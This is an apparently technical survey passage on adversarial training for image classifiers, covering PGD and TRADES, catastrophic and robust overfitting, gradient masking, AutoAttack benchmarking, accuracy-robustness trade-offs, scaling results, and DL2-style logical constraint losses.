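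The formula resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σᵢ |wᵢ| to the loss. But here the term is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, while the effect of an L1 penalty does not. When Goodfellow and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that if the perturbation set uses L2 distance instead, adversarial training of a linear classifier on separable data converges towards the boundary with the largest L2 margin.

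### Why the gradient at the attacked point can be used

The worst point depends on the weights, but the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem explains when this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over the perturbation set. If the perturbation set is closed and bounded, the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and a single point δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, t)

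The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the worst point. In the linear example, the worst point did not move during the update, so ignoring its dependence on the weights introduced no error.

Real training breaks these conditions. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, but Mądry and colleagues consider these harmless because training almost never lands exactly on one. A bigger problem is that PGD may return a local peak instead of the highest point. They argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that peak is the maximum. A small enough step will then lower the loss at that adversarial example, but not necessarily at worse ones elsewhere in the set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the attack falls far short of the maximum, the update can be misleading.

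Mądry and colleagues also made a mistake in applying the theorem. They state that a step against the gradient at any worst point lowers the worst-case loss, even if several points tie for the maximum. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and when points tie, a step against the gradient can raise it too.

Suppose two altered images tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses in two of the weights are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step against the first gradient, in the direction (−2, −1), lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the robust loss, which is the higher of the two, goes up. A step in the direction (0, −1) would lower both. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the robust loss can rise whatever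 the learning rate, and proposes a method that looks for a direction that lowers it. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster early in training, but standard PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory cannot explain this.

The theory is stronger for simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, bound the number of training steps for two-layer networks on linearly separable data, using a modified loss for the attack. For deep networks, the main justification is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

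### The experiments of Mądry and colleagues

On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 99.2% of clean images but only 6.4% of images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.3. After PGD training, the figures were 98.8% and 95.6%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack and to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts. When the attacker had to prepare the images on a different network, accuracy stayed above 95%.

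CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table shows the percentage of test images that a wide residual network classified correctly at ε = 8/255 for each training method Mądry and colleagues used.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

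PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. These results were unusually good in 2017, though scores have since risen and attacks have become stronger. The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, but PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise.

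Network size also mattered. The MNIST experiments started with a tiny network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they ended up giving the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The proposed explanation is that separating whole boxes around the images requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images.

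The MNIST network was small enough to inspect, and only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter works as a threshold, setting every pixel below some level to zero, so a small change to a dark pixel has no effect. However, PGD fooled a network with these features built in by hand on every test image, so the thresholds alone were not enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which makes them unusually easy to threshold. Colour photographs lack this property, which may partly explain the large gap between the two datasets.

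### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but whose perturbation set contains an image that it gets wrong. Reducing one can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which points lie on a line and their true label alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

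Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), t) + (1/λ) · max_x′ L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the prediction can move within the perturbation set, and 1/λ sets its weight. As with standard robustness, the second term doesn't use the true label. The attack in TRADES therefore maximizes the change in the prediction, whereas standard adversarial training maximizes the loss on the label. The search can't start at x itself, because the difference between the predictions is smallest there and its gradient is zero, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise before taking PGD steps.

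Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, the same change increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

With a larger CIFAR-10 network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under the 20-step attack, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its natural error was 2.4 points higher (15.1% against 12.7%), but the boundary error that the attack found was 12 points lower (28.3% against 40.3%). A 1,000-step attack lowered the accuracy of TRADES only to 56.4%, so the advantage does not come from stopping the attack too early.

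### What a low loss would guarantee

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small enough worst-case loss rules out every allowed attack, known or unknown. For cross-entropy the threshold is easy to find. The loss is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the true class, so

max_δ L(θ, x + δ, t) < log 2 ≈ 0.693

means that pₜ is above 1/2 everywhere in the perturbation set, so the network classifies x robustly.

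A loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, but a higher loss doesn't rule one out, because the true class can have the highest probability even when that probability, pₜ, is below 1/2. With ten classes, the prediction is certain to be wrong only when pₜ falls below 1/10, which is a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30. Between log 2 and log 10, the prediction can be right or wrong.

A low average gives a weaker guarantee. If the true worst-case loss averages 0.1 over a test set, at most about 14% of the images (0.1 / 0.693) can have a worst-case loss of log 2 (0.693) or more. So at least about 86% are robust, but we can't tell which ones from the average.

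Adversarial training does not compute the true maximum. PGD returns one point in the perturbation set, and the loss there is a lower bound on the maximum. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.3, the maximum could still be 5, so a PGD loss below log 2 does not prove that the network classifies every perturbed version of the image correctly. Proving that requires an upper bound on the maximum, which certified training provides.

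### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

Without a proof, Mądry and colleagues proposed a weaker kind of security, against "first-order" attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient. They conjectured that no such attack will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all of them. They compared this restriction on the attacker to cryptography, which usually assumes an adversary with limited computing power.

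Their main evidence comes from running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each dataset. The peaks it found were about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

This shows that PGD is consistent on those images, which is useful to know. It does not show that higher peaks are absent, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Consider a network whose lead for the true class is

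1 − 40 · max(0, m − 0.05)

where m is the smallest change among ten particular pixels and ε = 0.1. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly. If all ten pixels rise by 0.1, the lead is −1 and the prediction is wrong. But the function is completely flat unless all ten have risen by more than 0.05, so PGD gets no gradient to follow until then. A random start satisfies this with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Even 100,000 restarts would miss the error about 91% of the time.

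Nobody designed the trained networks this way, and some evidence suggests that PGD misses little on small ones. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a small MNIST network with PGD and then computed its exact robustness at ε = 0.1. The network classified 97.7% of the images correctly under PGD attack, and exact verification showed that it was robust on 96.7%. At ε = 0.3, the radius used for training, exact verification was too slow to complete.

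The conjecture is also less precise than it sounds, because "PGD" covers attacks of very different strength. On MNIST, accuracy was almost 4 points lower under the strongest of Mądry and colleagues' PGD attacks than under the weakest. The choice of loss can matter far more, as it did when Flinkow and colleagues ran two first-order attacks with different losses on the same networks. The comparison with cryptography therefore overstates the support for the conjecture. Cryptographers try to rule out every efficient attack, often by showing that any such attack would also solve a well-studied hard problem, whereas the conjecture rests on how a few particular attacks performed.

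### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Because PGD training takes so much computation, researchers returned to FGSM. Wong and colleagues found that a small change could make FGSM training work: start from a random point in the perturbation set, take one step of 1.25ε and clip the result. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way scored 46.1% under a strong PGD attack, compared with 0% when training started from the clean image. With the same speed improvements, 7-step PGD training scored 50.7% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Single-step training was therefore much faster but slightly less effective, although Wong and colleagues called it just as effective as PGD training.

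They also noticed that in failed runs the network first became fairly robust and then quickly lost all its robustness, which they named catastrophic overfitting. In one run reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

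This can happen because training lowers the loss at the point the attack returns, and that loss is only a lower bound on the worst case. Changes to the weights can therefore weaken the attack without making the network more robust. FGSM depends on the loss being nearly linear within the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this linearity as the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point, which is 1 for a linear model. During the collapse the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image was no longer a good indication of how the loss changed across the rest of the set.

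The collapse also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

#### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by exposing the network to the whole perturbation set, whereas plain FGSM only produces its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD images moved to the corners of the set. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, about the same as the 50.5% from normal PGD training, so variety in the perturbations was not the main factor.

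A simpler explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With early stopping in both runs, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random version, at 45.4% against 45.6%. Random starts raised the largest radius at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Even training with two PGD steps collapsed at larger radii.

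Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients in the perturbation set pointing the same way. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. Other remedies add more noise or adjust the step size for each image.

#### A change that the training loss barely registers

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches to study catastrophic overfitting as it happened. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. More frequent measurements showed that the whole drop took 75 batches. A running average of the weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed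 ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared, so minimizing the training loss does almost nothing to undo the change.

Pan's remedy is to test the network after each pass through the data and reset it to the averaged weights if accuracy under PGD has dropped by more than 8 points. The resets aren't enough for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan combined the resets with a training loss that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

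With them, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% in the same benchmark, which Pan co-wrote, but took about twice as long. On CIFAR-100, the single-step method scored slightly higher, at 27.2% against 26.9%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

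The test that triggers a reset also has to be strong enough to detect the collapse. During the collapse, accuracy against a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the 10-step attack was breaking the network. In one of Pan's failed runs, even the 10-step score on the validation images stayed high after the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

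## What adversarial training costs and what extra data adds

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute per training step and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much robustness the model gains, which tests against attacks can badly overstate.

### Gradient masking

Many defences have looked strong only because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient is little help in finding them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this as one of the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later fails.

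Multiplying all of a trained classifier's logits by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But if the true class's logit was 0.2 above the next highest, it is now 200 above, and the other class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the image is counted as robust even if an adversarial example exists.

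Randomness can have a similar effect. The defence in the 2024 evaluation randomly altered each image before classifying it. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, and holding the random choices constant made it much smoother. That plot alone would have been strong evidence against the defence's original scores.

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence. Against the scaled logits, the tester only needs to divide them by 1,000 before computing the loss. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the tester can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients and still test the results on the real network. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 includes using adaptive attacks, using several different attacks and checking that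 each has converged.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for every defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, therefore offered a standard test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It now consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss;
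- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Requiring this can lower the score even when the attacks are equally strong. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, each alone gives a score of 60%, but if they break completely different images, the combined score is 20%.

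RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To exclude the easiest forms of gradient masking, it requires networks to have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying.

AutoAttack still misses some masking. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it appeared to raise the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below the network's score without the add-on. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of about two points likewise became a small loss.

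### An audit with mislabelled training images

An average score also gives no indication of how weak a network is at its weakest points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to find such points by planting them. Their audit works as follows:

1. Use a reference network to pick training images that a small perturbation seems likely to push into another class.
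2. Replace each image's label with the most likely wrong class. These images are the canaries.
3. Train the network with its usual defence and keep only the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
4. Run a 20-step PGD attack on each of these canaries to bring back the original label.

With 1% canaries and the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries. The attack restored the original label for 91.1% of those, and for 61.1% at half the usual radius. A conventional attack succeeded on only 36.8% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly.

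The two figures are not directly comparable. A canary is an image with a false label, surrounded by similar images with true ones, so the network's wrong answer is likely to be fragile, and a "successful attack" here restores the right answer. An additional experiment with TRADES suggests how much this matters. The recovery rate was 64% for carefully chosen canaries and 52% for canaries that Jung and Szyller chose at random and gave random wrong labels, compared with about 39% for the conventional attack. Roughly half of the gap between 39% and 64% therefore appears without any search for weak points.

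The audit is more useful for showing that methods with similar average robust accuracy can behave differently. PGD training and TRADES differed by less than two points in robust accuracy but by 27 points in canary recovery. But part of that difference may come from the canaries, since the TRADES network learned 98% of the false labels.

### Training time

For each batch, ordinary training needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training with a k-step attack needs k + 1 of each.

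The compute needed rises by somewhat less than this because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels. Suppose that a forward pass, passing the gradient back to the pixels, and computing the gradients for the weights each take one unit of compute. An ordinary training step then takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2, so k-step PGD training takes (2k + 3)/3 times as much compute as ordinary training, or about 5.7 times for k = 7. TRADES also trains on the clean image, which adds 3 units, so with ten steps it takes 26/3, or about 8.7, times as much. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar factor of 9 for the ten-step training that is common on CIFAR-10.

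Researchers often use shorter attacks on ImageNet, where even ordinary training takes a lot of compute. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained its four main networks with three PGD steps, which by the same formula takes three times as much compute as ordinary training.

### Robust overfitting

Image classifiers can usually train long after they fit their training data without losing much test accuracy. Under adversarial training, however, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks, commonly soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, is gradual and occurs even with strong multi-step attacks, unlike catastrophic overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found it on several datasets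 and reported that stopping PGD training early helped about as much as nearly all earlier refinements to the method.

Engineers need to measure robustness during training to know when to stop. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after each pass through the data, and keeps the weights that perform best. Wu and colleagues used the final weights instead to keep the process simple, which also let them train on all the real images.

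### Lower clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows their mean clean accuracy and its difference from that of ordinary networks, in percentage points. The last column covers only robust networks for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

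| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary network | Against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8 | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.5 | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.6 | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.1 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, but it's still rough because the results for ordinary training come from other papers with different training recipes. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same architectures on ImageNet with and without adversarial training and found a loss of about 10 points.

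In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training with small perturbations raised the clean accuracy of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but lowered that of convolutional networks.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They used a simple model of data with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features, say 1,000, are each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label.

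The sign of the average of the weak features gives the right class 99.9% of the time, because the average has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can shift that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

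No classifier can have both the higher accuracy and the robustness. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a clean −1 example. An answer that is right for the first is wrong for the second, and only the strong feature is left to tell them apart, at odds of at most 95 to 5. It follows that

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error

so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

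This bound holds for every classifier, so in this model more data would not help. The dispute is over whether photographs resemble the model. Suppose that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. Their perturbation sets then don't overlap, and a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. With two classes, A and B, one can use the score

s(x) = (distance to the nearest B image) − (distance to the nearest A image)

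Within ε of an A image, the second distance is at most ε and the first is more than ε, so the score is positive. The score also changes smoothly, by at most twice the distance moved. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reported that common image datasets are separated in this way, and concluded that training methods are at fault for failing to find such smooth functions.

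The separation among images in a dataset suggests that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy may come from a shortage of data or of good training methods, and may not be unavoidable. This isn't proof, because the separation may not hold for all possible images. If the conflict does come from such a shortage, more data should raise both clean and robust accuracy.

### From ordinary augmentation to generated images

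Augmentation is the easiest way to get more data, but the usual augmentations add little on top of adversarial training. Adversarial training is already a hard fitting problem, and strong augmentation makes it harder. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists two networks with the same design from the same paper, one trained with AutoAugment, which applies strong random changes to the images. AutoAugment raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 31.9% to 32.5%.

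Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues showed in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that augmentation helps more in combination with weight averaging. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each step:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

With τ = 0.995, a common choice, the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. Averaging works best when the versions of the network from those steps are all fairly robust and differ from each other. Robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, so averaging them works less well. Augmentation delays the overfitting, which leaves more good versions to average, even when augmentation barely improves the best single version.

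Generated images added much more. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images like those it trained on. After training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce millions of new ones without any outside photographs. Using a newer diffusion model, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 results show the progress for one large design, WideResNet-70-16:

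| Year | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 60.9 | 30.0 |
| 2021 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 1 million | 63.6 | 34.6 |
| 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million | 75.2 | 42.7 |

The training recipes also changed between these results, so the images don't account for all of the improvement. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and varied only the share of generated images. With real images alone, clean accuracy was 77.2% and accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%, and using only generated images gave almost the same results as using 90%. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, which probably makes this gain unusually large.

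Clean and robust accuracy rose together in both comparisons, as the data explanation predicts, but robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's L∞ comparison average 93.7% on clean images, and the best ordinary network scores 99.5%.

### How far can scale go?

By 2024 it was natural to ask whether more of everything would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

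L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Poorer generated images raise B and E.

The fit suggested that earlier networks had been too large for their training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute as the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues, scored 71.6%, almost a point higher. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the same paper's rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, an early open language model, took about 4 × 10²² operations. That is no more than about 40 times as many as the largest run, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

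The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. The operation count was extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so the exact number is unreliable. The prediction that progress by scale alone would be very slow is more credible.

To find out what made up the last 10%, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of the invalid images,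 most of the participants made the same mistake as the network.

A perturbation of radius 8/255 can change an image's correct label, so some answers counted as errors in the benchmark are reasonable. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, still far below the 96.5% estimated for people. The agreement between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the images were made by attacking this network, and attacking a different one would give people different images to judge.

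### Results since 2024

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% on clean images. They present this as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but it is only 1.3 points above the result of Bartoldson and colleagues. Much of the gain came from using a larger model and training it for longer. Their smaller transformer scored 71.3% after 2,000 passes, and the larger one needed 10,000 passes to reach the record. As of July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, according to Bunzel.

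Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% AutoAttack accuracy for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. Bunzel's comparison includes 30 ImageNet networks, all but one trained without extra data, and the most robust scores 62.1%.

### Other perturbations and everyday damage

All these scores apply to the type of perturbation used in training. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. An L∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can change every value by 0.031, for an L2 distance of up to 1.74. An L2 attack with the usual radius of 0.5 is limited to a smaller total distance, but it can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

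In practice, some robustness carries over from one distance to another, and scale helps. The billion-parameter ImageNet network trained only against L∞ attacks, yet beat the previous best L∞-trained networks by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. Smaller networks can still be vulnerable to attacks under other distances. *Auto-ART* (2026), which attacked ten L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under all three distances, argues that such tests expose failures that a test under one distance misses. How serious these failures look depends heavily on the radius chosen for each distance.

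Everyday image corruptions often change pixels by far more than the limit used in adversarial training. Brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range changes every value by about 25/255, three times the CIFAR-10 limit, yet the picture remains easy to recognise. This helps explain why adversarial training did so little against corruptions in the AugMix experiments. A network that must handle both adversarial attacks and corruptions such as fog needs training for both.

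## Turning a logical constraint into a training loss

Data augmentation and adversarial training mostly teach a network to give a known correct answer on altered inputs. But some requirements don't specify a correct answer. For example, an engineer may only want to rule out certain outputs, or make serious mistakes rarer than harmless ones. A logical formula can state such requirements directly.

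Classification robustness, which compares the true class with every other class, is a simple example.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, point out that it is better to mistake a 100 km/h limit for another speed limit than for a stop sign. The corresponding rule is that a misread speed-limit sign should still be read as a speed-limit sign. The network has no single output for speed limits in general, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the speed-limit classes. Whenever the true label is a speed limit, this total must be at least, say, 0.98 for every x′.

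A well-known set of rules comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take measurements such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Worse choices get higher scores. Under one rule, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower (at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more). The rule leaves the choice of advice open. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* describes this as typical of control systems, because designers usually want to forbid only the unsafe actions.

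### The DL2 translation

Gradient descent reduces a number, but a logical formula is only true or false. DL2, a system by Fischer and colleagues, uses four rules to turn the formula into a number. In these rules, a and b are quantities computed from the input and the network, A and B are formulas, and ξ is a positive constant.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
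| A and B | loss(A) + loss(B) |
| A or B | loss(A) × loss(B) |

The other comparisons are defined from these. For example, a = b means "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which gives the loss |a − b|, and a < b means "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". "If A then B" becomes "(not A) or B". DL2 has no separate rule for negation, so it moves each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, then replaces the comparison with its opposite. "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a.

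*A General Framework* mistakenly swaps the sum and the product in a table. If "and" were a product, the loss would be zero whenever one condition was satisfied, even if the other was violated.

The loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. We can prove this by starting with the comparisons and working outwards. For a ≤ b, the loss max(a − b, 0) is zero if the comparison is true and positive otherwise, and the rule for ≠ gives zero exactly when the two numbers differ. No loss is negative, and a sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero, so the loss of "A and B" is zero exactly when both formulas are true. The loss of "A or B" is a product, so it is zero exactly when at least one of the formulas is true. Moving the negations inwards doesn't change what the formula means, so the result holds for formulas of any length.

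Suppose a network gives the true class a logit of 2.0 and two other classes 2.5 and 1.0. Classification robustness requires 2.5 ≤ 2.0 and 1.0 ≤ 2.0 at this point, so the loss is

max(2.5 − 2.0, 0) + max(1.0 − 2.0, 0) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

Gradient descent on the logits would raise the first and lower the second at the same rate, leaving the third unchanged. Once the first two have each moved by 0.25, they tie at 2.25 and the constraint loss is zero. The cross-entropy is still 0.83, so minimizing it would continue to raise the first logit relative to the others. For the constraint loss to produce a lead, the engineer has to include one in the formula, for example by requiring every other logit to be at least 1 lower than the first.

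The ACAS Xu rule uses "or", because "clear of conflict" avoids the highest score if any of the other four scores is higher. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 3.0 and the others score 2.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 0. The others fall short by 1, 2, 0.5 and 3, and the loss is the product of these gaps, which is 3. The derivative with respect to each gap is the product of the other three, which is 6 for the smallest gap and between 1 and 3 for the rest. Training therefore gives the most weight to the alternative that is closest to satisfying the rule.

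### A traffic-sign formula without the true label

Flinkow and colleagues trained on a slightly different formula from the speed-sign rule above. They sorted the classes of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs. The formula requires each group's total probability to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Because the six totals add up to 1, exactly one group must receive at least 0.98.

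But this formula doesn't include the true label, so a network that classifies a speed-limit sign as a stop sign with 99% confidence satisfies it. The loss doesn't depend on the true label either. For a group with a total probability p between 0.02 and 0.98, the loss is (p − 0.02)(0.98 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If the speed-limit group gets only 0.4 on a picture of a speed-limit sign, minimizing this part of the loss lowers that probability further, and the ordinary prediction loss has to counteract it.

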